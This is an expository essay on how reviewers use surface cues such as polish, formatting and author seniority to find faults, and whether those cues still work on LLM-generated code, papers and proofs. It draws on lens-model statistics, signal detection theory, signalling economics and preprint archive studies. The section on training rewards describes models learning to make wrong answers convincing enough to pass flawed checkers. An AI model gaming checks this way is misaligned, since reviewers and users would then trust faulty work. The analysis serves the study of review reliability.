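# Reviewers' Cues for Spotting Errors and How They Fail on Machine-Generated Work

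## What reviewers look for, and how a cue's worth is measured

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before other people rely on it. Software teams review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program, before they merge it. Journals and conferences send papers to referees, and mathematicians referee one another's proofs. All these reviewers look for faults, meaning errors of substance: a bug, a security hole, a false step, a reference to a work that does not exist. Faults take time to find, so experienced reviewers use cues. A cue is a feature they can spot quickly, such as a typo, an odd font or an unfamiliar name, and use to guess whether the work is correct and how hard it is to read. Reviewers learned their cues on work that people wrote. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now also produce code, papers and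 proofs, and whether the old cues still point to faults there is an open question. Psychologists worked out how to measure a cue's worth decades before this question arose.

### Why reviewers read selectively

Reviewers rarely check a paper completely, though in principle they could. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) describes the usual procedure at a mathematics journal: the editor picks a single referee, sets a deadline and gives few other instructions. Mathematicians disagree about whether the referee has to check the proofs at all, and some regard correctness as the author's responsibility. One critic, Nathanson, believes that for most papers the referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems in order. This is only his opinion, and the description of the procedure rests largely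 on guidebooks and one editor's experience. Still, it is easy to believe that referees are short of time. One proof in geometry, by Almgren, runs to 1,728 pages, and Thomas Hales wrote that he would count himself fortunate to work through it in a year. Another mathematician told an interviewer that when a famous colleague's 50-page paper arrives in a busy week, "you have a tendency of believing that it is correct".

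Some journals screen papers before sending them for full refereeing. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed editors of pure mathematics journals, describes "quick opinions", in which the editor asks an expert whether a result matters before asking a referee whether it is right. Software teams are also short of reviewers' time as the volume of code grows. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about reviewing, quotes one of them: "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available".

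Reviewers therefore divide their attention unevenly. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians and identified three ways of reading a published proof: line by line, in modules, or by appeal to the authority of others who have already read it. Appealing to authority takes almost no effort, but mathematicians may do it less as they gain experience. Dreher and Heinze (2018) report that professors relied less on the community and on peer-reviewed journals than doctoral students and postdocs did, and suggest that professors have refereed enough papers to know how the process works.

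### Cues in code, papers and proofs

A reviewer who opens a pull request first sees its style, such as the indentation, the variable names and any dead code. A variable called "temp2" in a payment routine suggests that the programmer was in a hurry and may have left a case untested. There is little research on which features catch a reviewer's eye. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found three eye-tracking studies. In one of them, Begel and Vrzakova sorted the code elements that may trigger a comment into five kinds.

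There is more research on the author's record. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each rated the same four pieces of code, with a label that randomly described the author as a beginner ("Level 1") or a senior engineer ("Principal"). Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure under the senior label, but left about as many comments either way. Reviewers may not know they do this. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues summarise, every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

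Reviewers of papers look at the prose and the references. An anonymous reviewer for the engineering society IEEE listed his own cues in a Hacker News discussion that ColinWright (2012) started. He put gross grammatical mistakes first, on the theory that "sloppiness in language correlates with sloppiness in research", followed by missing references and too many citations of the author's own work. Researchers have since measured the link between sloppy language and sloppy research in archives of papers.

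Software can pick up cues of this kind too. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) describes a program that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. An appendix, many equations or theorems, plenty of recent references and the length of the title all contributed to its predictions. In *Deep Paper Gestalt*, Huang (2018) trained a neural network only on the appearance of the pages. On computer-vision papers from 2018, it was right 92% of the time, and it could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting 0.4% of the good ones. But "good" here means accepted at the main conference, so the network may have learned what reviewers like and nothing about what is correct. *PaperScorer* (2026) adds that the original evidence mixed visual presentation with cues to the author and the venue.

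Reviewers of a proof look at its typesetting and at how much space it gives each step. A weak author may spend a page on a routine calculation and one line on the difficult step. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao remarks that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and "emphasize the wrong things". Reviewers are also influenced by who wrote the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians short proofs with small gaps, first as a colleague's lecture material and then as a student's work. Most accepted the proofs as the colleague's but criticised the same text as the student's. One said she had read the colleague's proof assuming it would be "correct and good". Some of the difference is reasonable, since a lecturer may leave a gap on purpose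 for the class to fill, while a student has to show that she can fill it. The colleague's version also always came first, so a second reading may have sharpened the criticism.

### Aaronson's ten signs

Reviewers seldom write their cues down. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote his down in January 2008, after several people had asked him about a preprint that claimed a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He doubted the claim without having read the preprint. Three commenters thought it looked good, but the claim then failed. *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* is about how to decide "in ten minutes or less" whether such a paper is worth reading. Aaronson granted that the author's name plays some role, but he set it aside because of the danger of elitism and used only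 what a reader can infer from the text.

| | Sign, in brief | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics | Glance at a page |
| 2 | They don't understand the question | Know the problem |
| 3 | The approach seems to yield something much stronger, maybe even false, and they never discuss it | Try the argument on a neighbouring problem |
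| 4 | The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention | Know the result |
| 5 | They switch to "weasel words" by the end | Compare abstract and conclusion |
| 6 | The paper jumps into technicalities without a new idea | Look for the idea |
| 7 | It doesn't build on previous work | Check the references |
| 8 | It wastes space on standard material | Skim the opening |
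| 9 | It "waxes poetic" about practical or philosophical consequences | Skim the introduction |
| 10 | The techniques seem "too wimpy" for the problem | Weigh the methods against the difficulty |

Signs 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9 mostly concern presentation. A reader can check them in minutes, and an author can remove them without improving the proof. The other five require mathematical judgment. Aaronson considered the tenth the hardest to apply and often the decisive one.

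Aaronson gave a figure only for the first sign, not using TeX, which he said "already catches at least 60% of wrong mathematical breakthroughs". He named the physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Lov Grover among the few people known to do good work without it. The figure is half joking and rests on his own reading. He also warned that a paper can fail several tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. Readers can also disagree about whether a paper shows a given sign. A commenter objected that the celebrated and correct proof that a computer can test quickly whether a number is prime shows signs 6, 7 and 10. Aaronson answered that he had seen a big new idea in it the first time he read it. Other mathematicians still took up the list. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) recommends such tests for an initial screen, after claimed solutions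 of two famous problems had collapsed within a year.

### Cue validity and cue use

The standard framework for testing whether a sign on such a list works is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, though Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider. A judge cannot directly see the thing being judged, such as tomorrow's weather or the soundness of a proof, and has to infer it from cues, as if through a lens. Brunswik called the strength of a cue's association with the truth its ecological validity, or "cue validity" for short. The weight the cue carries in the judgment is called cue use.

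A cue's validity and reviewers' use of it can differ in size and even in direction. Butler and colleagues assigned seniority labels at random, so the labels had no validity, but they still changed the ratings. Outside the experiment, the label may carry some information. In more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance than junior ones. By a rough estimate, bias on identical code could account for a third of that gap, and the rest may reflect real differences in the code. Butler and colleagues also cite a case in which reviewers used a cue in the opposite direction from its validity. On the code-sharing site GitHub, reviewers accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when they could not see the author's gender, and less often when they could.

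To put numbers on both sides, researchers fit two weighted sums of the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the judge's verdict. The lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out, connects them:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth.
- Rₑ is environmental predictability: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth.
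- Rₛ is response consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own verdicts. It drops when the judge treats like cases differently.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something real that is missing from the list of cues, or uses the cues in a non-linear way.

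If the list contains only surface cues, C reflects what reviewers learn from actually reading the work, such as finding a false step on page nine, which no surface cue would reveal. If the surface cues lose all connection with correctness, Rₑ is zero, so the first term is zero and achievement falls to C·√(1 − Rₛ²). A reviewer whose verdicts depend only on the surface cues (Rₛ = 1) then has an achievement of zero.

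Karelaia and Hogarth gathered 78 papers covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments, on subjects from weather to job candidates. On average, achievement (rₐ) was 0.55, matching (G) 0.81, predictability (Rₑ) 0.79, consistency (Rₛ) 0.80, and the correlation between residuals (C) only 0.05, so nearly all of the achievement came through the listed cues. Matching fell from 0.88 to 0.71 once there were more than three cues, and a pull request or a paper has many more. Consistency had almost no correlation with predictability (0.08). Judges were about as consistent where the cues predicted little as where they predicted a lot, so a reviewer's consistency is poor evidence that the cues work.

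### Misses, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

A single correlation doesn't distinguish between two errors with very different consequences: misses, where the reviewer accepts faulty work, and false alarms, where the reviewer rejects or flags sound work. Signal detection theory treats them separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) applies the theory to any task in which someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as industrial inspection. The inspector feels some degree of suspicion about each item and flags the item if that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average, but the distributions for faulty and sound items overlap.

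Let H be the hit rate, the share of faulty items that the inspector flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the inspector flags. The miss rate is 1 − H. Writing z for the function that turns a proportion into a standard score on the normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the inspector cannot tell faulty work from sound work. The criterion, c, locates the threshold relative to the point where the two curves cross. It is negative when the inspector flags readily and positive when he lets a good deal pass. If H is 93.32% and F is 30.85%, d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.50. The formulas assume normal distributions with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal spread is often doubtful. By the same arithmetic, the page-appearance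 classifier that Huang trained, with H at 50% and F at 0.4%, has a c of about 1.33 and a high d′ of about 2.65, but this d′ measures sensitivity to whether a paper was accepted.

The two measures call for different remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items late in a shift, usually because their criterion has drifted while their sensitivity has not. Telling them to be stricter can then help. But if a reviewer passes too much bad machine-written work because he can no longer tell it from good work, being stricter will only replace misses with false alarms. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for testing how well job candidates use an AI system, and they use the theory to model the tasks that involve checking.

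### When experience makes a cue trustworthy

Most reviewers have never computed a d′. They trust their cues because the cues have worked before, and whether that trust is sound depends on how they acquired it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting the failures of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for documenting its successes, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighters who sense that a building is about to collapse plausibly meet both conditions, while people who pick individual stocks do not meet the first.

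One of their cases is closely relevant to reviewers who move to a new kind of material. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, and a few of the cues they used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A cue that is valid in one population may not be valid in another. A nurse who applied those adult signs to newborns would have been wrong, despite having real experience.

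Reviewers in the three trades don't have equal chances to learn from their mistakes. When code crashes, its reviewer can learn from it the same day, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Aaronson's remark that in mathematics "sooner or later the truth comes out" is fair for claims about famous problems, but an ordinary paper with one referee may never get a second careful reader. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. An editor who rejects untidy papers unread and counts each rejection as a bad paper caught makes a milder form of the same mistake.

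The reviewer also may not feel that anything is wrong. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy" produces too much confidence. Fluent prose, tidy references and clean formatting can easily have a common cause, in which case they amount to a single cue. Kahneman and Klein list several requirements for replacing a human judge with a formula, one of which is that changing conditions are unlikely to make the formula obsolete. A reviewer's habits are somewhat like a formula and need to meet the same requirement.

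### A worked example

An invented example shows the effect of changing only a cue's validity. People produce 100 submissions and a machine produces another 100, with 20 faulty ones in each batch. The cue is whether a submission looks sloppy.

| | Human batch | Machine batch |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty and sloppy | 12 | 1 |
| Faulty and neat | 8 | 19 |
| Sound and sloppy | 8 | 4 |
| Sound and neat | 72 | 76 |
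| Chance that a sloppy submission is faulty | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that a neat submission is faulty | 10% | 20% |
| Cue validity (correlation of sloppiness with faults) | 0.50 | 0 |
| d′ of sloppiness as a sign of faults | 1.53 | 0 |

Suppose that careful reading catches 90% of faults and light reading 30%, and that the reviewer reads only the sloppy submissions carefully. In the human batch, she catches 0.9 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 = 13.2 of the 20 faults and misses 6.8. In the machine batch, she catches 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.6 and misses 13.4, although she uses the cue in the same way and the batch has the same number of faults.

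She catches 6.6 fewer faults partly because she now reads only 5 submissions carefully instead of 20, since so few look sloppy. If she still read 20 machine submissions carefully but chose them at random, she would expect to catch 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 16 = 8.4 faults. Returning to her old effort would therefore recover only 1.8 of the lost catches. The other 4.8 are lost because she no longer knows which submissions to read carefully. To catch 13.2 faults again by choosing at random, she would have to read 60 of the 100 carefully, three times as many as before.

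A harsher reviewer, who rejects sloppy work on sight, makes the other error of rejecting sound work. In the human batch he rejects 20 submissions, of which 8 are sound. In the machine batch he rejects only 5, of which 4 are sound. His false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of his rejections that are mistaken rises from 40% to 80%.

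## Why polish and correctness can come apart in machine-generated work

Polish, meaning fluent prose, tidy formatting and conventional style, can predict correctness only if something connects the two. A missing comma does not make a proof false, and a badly named variable does not crash a program. In human work, the author connects polish to correctness. That connection may break when a machine does the writing, and there are reasons to think readers will be slow to notice.

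### One cause behind both

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a "smell test" that many mathematicians would recognise. Mathematicians with good intuition tend to write convincing proofs that are largely correct, with errors that others can usually fix. Those without it tend to leave enough superficial problems that a reader can reasonably be suspicious before checking any steps. Klowden and Tao offer this as experience, without data.

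Skill then affects both polish and correctness. In the simplest linear model, if nothing else connects the two, the correlation between them is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the correlation between skill and polish and *b* is the correlation between skill and correctness. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the result is 0.49, which is high enough to make polish a useful cue. If a writer's work is equally polished whether it is right or wrong, *a* is zero, and polish and correctness are uncorrelated however large *b* is.

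A language model learned to write from finished human text, and it typesets a false lemma as neatly as a true one, with almost no effort. Klowden and Tao observe that AI-generated mathematics can look "superficially flawless" and still assert, for instance, that all odd numbers are prime, a mistake that human mathematicians unlearn early in their training. Stronger models presumably make fewer such crude mistakes, but the argument only requires that their faulty work look as polished as their correct work.

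The argument is strongest for unedited output from a single model. Across several models, the better ones may both write and reason better, so *a* need not be zero. People also edit model output, and someone who deletes a stray line of chatbot talk from a paper may also have checked the references, in which case the tidiness again reflects a person's care.

### What a costly signal needs

Authors know that readers notice polish, and they can choose how much effort to put into it. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that such effort is informative when it is easier for more able people. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies his mechanism to job applications. Any worker could improve her chances by putting more effort into the application, but only able workers find it easy enough to be worthwhile.

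Suppose an author will spend up to R in effort to be seen as a strong author, and a given level of polish takes c₁ in effort for a strong author and c₂ for a weak one. As long as c₁ < R < c₂, only strong authors will polish their work to that level, so readers can use polish to identify them. If a language model lowers c₂ below R, weak authors will polish their work to that level too, and readers can no longer use it to tell the two groups apart.

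*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example in which a professor recommends a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical. A strong letter takes the professor 4 units of effort. In equilibrium, he writes one for every strong student and half of the typical ones, and the employer hires two-thirds of the students who have one. An AI assistant then reduces the effort to 1. Students get fewer jobs, and the professor is worse off too, because he cannot commit himself to not using the assistant. By the same arithmetic, the employer now hires only one in six students with a strong letter. Two-thirds of the students with strong letters are still strong, but the employer has to reject most of them to keep the professor from writing a strong letter for everybody. Polish that takes little effort therefore leads reviewers to reject good work as well as accept bad work.

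Quality can still signal a strong author when AI makes it easier to produce, because strong authors can respond by producing more. Vaccari (2026) models this response in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. As an invented example, suppose recognition is worth 10 hours of work, and each unit of quality takes a weak author 2 hours and a strong author 1. Five units are enough to deter the weak author, and they take the strong author 5 hours. If AI cuts the time per unit to 0.5 and 0.4 hours, the weak author gives up only at 20 units, which take the strong author 8 hours. Quality still distinguishes the strong author, but she has to produce four times as much and gains less. If AI made the two times equal, she would gain nothing by setting herself apart.

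Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar result for workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Less able workers buy it, while the most able buy none and often work harder than before, and the market can still infer everyone's ability. The market can no longer do so as the price of AI output approaches zero, because standing out is no longer worthwhile.

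Polish is a poor candidate for this kind of escalation because it has a ceiling. An author can respond to easy imitation with more experiments or tests, but once every submission is free of typos, an author can't stand out by sending a cleaner one. A reviewer who relies on surface cues can therefore take little reassurance from the models in which signals survive.

Job applications provide some evidence. Galdin and Silbert studied applications for coding jobs on the freelancing platform Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker completed the job. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more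 tailored ones tended to involve less effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks on the same platform fell by 52% after the tool was introduced. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers turned to work histories instead.

These employers adapted to the change, but other readers may not have. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is widely used. Job applications are also only a partial analogy for review, because an employer has to infer a worker's ability, whereas a reviewer with enough time can check the proof or code directly.

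### What training rewards

Models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then train them further by rewarding some answers over others, and the reward can favour answers that look right. Human raters can only mark down the faults they notice, and automated graders usually check only the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sums up the automated approach as "check the destination, skip the path". For example, a code patch is graded on whether it passes the tests, and the model can use any method to produce it.

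*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in such automatic checks, defines two error rates. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the checker rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. If a share *p* of the answers are right, the average reward is

p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺

If a model is right 60% of the time and its checker accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, the model's average reward is 0.68. The model can raise this to 0.80 by getting 75% of its answers right, or by staying at 60% and making its wrong answers convincing enough that half of them pass. Training rewards both changes equally. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model can learn to exploit a systematic error in the checker but not a random one. If human raters consistently prefer confident, well-organised answers, that preference is systematic. One experiment has tested whether models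 trained with human feedback learn to exploit it.

Rewards for checkable outcomes lead to different problems. If the program compares only the final answer with a key, it rewards right answers that the model reached through a false step, which a referee who cares about the argument would call a fault. A proof assistant such as Lean avoids this by checking every step, but it doesn't reward readability. Klowden and Tao expect this kind of training to produce "odorless" proofs, which are correct but give the reader little insight. They point to the AI system AlphaProof's solutions to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which passed formal verification despite containing redundant or inexplicable steps. A referee who judged these solutions by instinct might well have rejected them even though they were correct.

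Formal checking can also miss errors in translating a theorem into formal language. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2, with zero tacitly excluded. A system that allowed zero could produce a certified "disproof" in which every step is valid.

### Why fluent text may seem truer

Readers may also tend to believe what they can read easily. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy-to-read ones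 more often, though the effect was small (about 0.13 standard deviations).

The effect of reading ease on belief may be smaller still. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. The evidence is weaker for the related idea that hard-to-read text makes people reason more carefully. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists an original effect of 0.64 standard deviations and a replication effect of −0.03.

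*Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes experiments in which the psychologist Christian Unkelbach first reproduced the colour effect, where people are more likely to judge a statement true if its colour makes it easy to read. He then added a learning phase in which the easy-to-read statements tended to be false, and participants' judgments reversed. People seem to learn from experience what fluency means, and reviewers gained their experience on human work. However, the colour of a sentence is very different from the organisation of a proof, and fluency is the weakest part of the theoretical case.

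### When faults become rare

Better models should make fewer mistakes, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors can do serious harm, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. More accurate output can therefore take more effort to verify. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the low-prevalence effect, and know it from visual search, the task of finding a target among other things.

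In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of fourteen radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the fourteen later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the share was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight by at least one. False alarms were somewhat less frequent in the clinic, 20% against 27%, but that difference could be chance.

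The criterion *c* calculated from these rates was −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists required more evidence before flagging a case when cancers were rare. Sensitivity, d′, was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the laboratory. But the figures pool data from different readers, and the settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues respond that motivation, at least, should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

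Across the wider literature, most of the effect appears to come from a shift in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards "nothing here", by 1.80 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

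The prediction for reviewers depends on feedback. The shift was larger when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time may do the opposite and widen their idea of a target as real targets become rare. Reviewers of proofs seldom get prompt feedback. Rare faults might make them accept work too readily or object to harmless oddities, and we can't tell which from the theory.

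A single kind of fault can be rare even when faults in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who has seen a thousand missing null checks but never a subtly wrong random-number generator may similarly be more likely to miss the generator fault, although these experiments did not require anyone to follow an argument.

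Total misses can also fall while the miss rate rises. At the rates Evans and colleagues measured, readers would miss 6 cancers per 100 cases when half the cases have cancer, and 0.3 when one in a hundred does. Better models should therefore still leave fewer faults in accepted work, unless the volume of work grows enough to cancel the gain. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications an agency receives, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

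Cues that are still valid also become less useful when errors are rarer. In the earlier example of 100 submissions, 60% of the sloppy human submissions were faulty. If the cue worked as well as before but only one submission in fifty was faulty instead of one in five, about 11% of the sloppy submissions would be faulty. A reviewer who followed the cue would then spend most of her time on sound work.

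A reviewer may also lose the incentive to look for errors as the model improves. If she catches 80% of errors, she raises accuracy from 80% to 96% when the model errs in 20% of cases, but only from 98% to 99.6% when it errs in 2%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of motivating people to check grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

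### Did polish ever matter much?

A sceptic could reply that experienced reviewers never relied much on polish. Aaronson called techniques too weak for the problem an often decisive sign of error, and that sign has nothing to do with polish. If reviewers gave surface cues little weight, they lose little when those cues stop working.

Research on phishing lends this some support. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues of five types in simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. About 7% clicked and 17% reported the email, and preliminary survey results suggest that clicking did not differ between types of cue. But expert referees may respond differently from these employees, and cues can matter even if no type matters more than another.

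Klowden and Tao believe that mathematicians increasingly rely on smell, because papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages. Polish probably has little influence on the verdict once someone has read the work closely, but it may have much more influence on whether anyone reads it closely, which is the decision reviewers need cues for.

### Could reviewers learn the machine's habits?

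Another objection is that even if the old cues fail, reviewers may soon learn new ones. Human authors differ in their bad habits, whereas one model may repeat the same habits across millions of pages. If it has learned in training to exploit a systematic weakness in a checker, the resulting fault should recur, and reviewers could learn to look for it. They might adjust quickly, since Unkelbach's participants reversed how they interpreted fluency within a single experiment.

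But they had a learning phase, and the relationship they learned stayed the same. Reviewers often wait months to find out whether they were right, and by then a new model with different habits may have replaced the old one. Developers can also train away any mannerism that raters dislike without removing the fault behind it. And many of the traces people notice, such as a favourite word, suggest that a machine wrote the text, not that it is wrong.

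### Four rival predictions

These arguments partly conflict, and they lead to four predictions about what happens to cue validity when a machine writes the work.

| Prediction | Why it might happen | What a study would find |
|---|---|---|
| Validity falls to zero | The model writes equally well whether or not it is right | Neat and untidy machine work have the same fault rate |
| Validity reverses | Training rewards convincing errors, or rewards correct results and ignores style | Neat machine work has more faults than untidy work |
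| Old cues still work | Better models, or more careful users, improve both polish and correctness | Untidy machine work has more faults, as in human work |
| New cues appear | Models have regular habits, or readers turn to evidence that is hard to fake | Another feature predicts faults where polish does not |

New cues can come from outside the text. Vaccari contrasts written output with "hard signals", such as a supervised work trial, in which AI is less able to substitute for the person. In mathematics, Klowden and Tao still see some value in asking whether the author can explain and defend how a proof came about, though they wonder whether future AI will pass that test too.

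More than one prediction can hold at once. A cue could lose its validity in proofs but keep it in code, and a new cue could appear whatever happens to the old ones. A study that mixes human and machine work can also mislead, because if nearly all machine work is neat and much human work is not, neatness partly indicates who wrote the work. Neatness will then tend to predict faults if the machine makes more of them than people do, and correctness if it makes fewer, even if neat and untidy machine work are equally likely to have faults. To tell which predictions hold, a study has to compare neat and untidy work from the same kind of author.

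## Archive studies of whether writing quality still tracks research quality

Researchers post papers to preprint archives, usually before peer review, and anyone can later look up which ones a journal or conference published. The archives are large enough to test whether writing quality still tracks research quality. For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), 676,000 from SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) and 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology). They conclude that complex writing, long a sign of good research, has become a sign of weak research in papers written with a large language model (LLM). The pattern appears in all three archives, but it is small and has several possible explanations.

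### Long words and publication

Authors rarely declare that they used an LLM, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the wording of each abstract. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in a later abstract an LLM had written or altered, and classed the preprint as LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 10%.

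They measured writing complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, reversing its sign so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since the start of 2023.

LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average. Preprints with more complex abstracts were less likely to reach publication if they were LLM-assisted, but more likely to if they were not. The table converts the coefficients in the paper's supplement into the approximate change in the odds of publication when an abstract is 20 points more complex, which takes about one extra syllable in every four words.

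| Archive | Human-written | LLM-assisted | Human-written, same month and field | LLM-assisted, same month and field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

On arXiv, most of the reversal disappears among papers from the same month and field. One likely reason is that a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to get published by June. For a paper with an even chance of publication, a 4% change in the odds is about one percentage point. Sorting human-written arXiv preprints by word length would have helped an editor almost not at all, so reviewers lose little without this cue.

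Kusumegi and colleagues repeated the test on submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. They could therefore use the scores from 28,000 reviews of 7,243 submissions instead of waiting for publication. The same 20-point increase in complexity was associated with a score about 0.10 higher for human-written papers and 0.06 lower for LLM-assisted ones, on a scale from 1 to 10.

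The reversal also held for syllables per word, promotional vocabulary and present-participle clauses, but it was much weaker for sentence length. It therefore mainly involves vocabulary, which is also the main basis of the method for detecting LLM use. The LLM-assisted abstracts with the longest words may be those where the model did most of the writing. If so, the negative slope would mean that heavier LLM users submitted weaker papers, and complexity would have no separate role.

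### Were reviewers fooled?

Kusumegi and colleagues' data don't show that "complex LLM-generated language often disguises weak scientific contributions", as they write. Editors and reviewers decide what is published, and if the language had disguised weak papers, they would have accepted them. Instead, they rejected complex LLM-assisted papers more often. They may have noticed that the content was thin, or recognised a machine's style and marked it down regardless of content. Publication also doesn't show how many accepted papers were wrong or how many rejected ones were sound.

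Complexity is also a poor measure of polish. The formula gives a clumsy sentence full of jargon a higher score than a clean, plain one, and it doesn't measure typos, formatting or how easy the argument is to follow.

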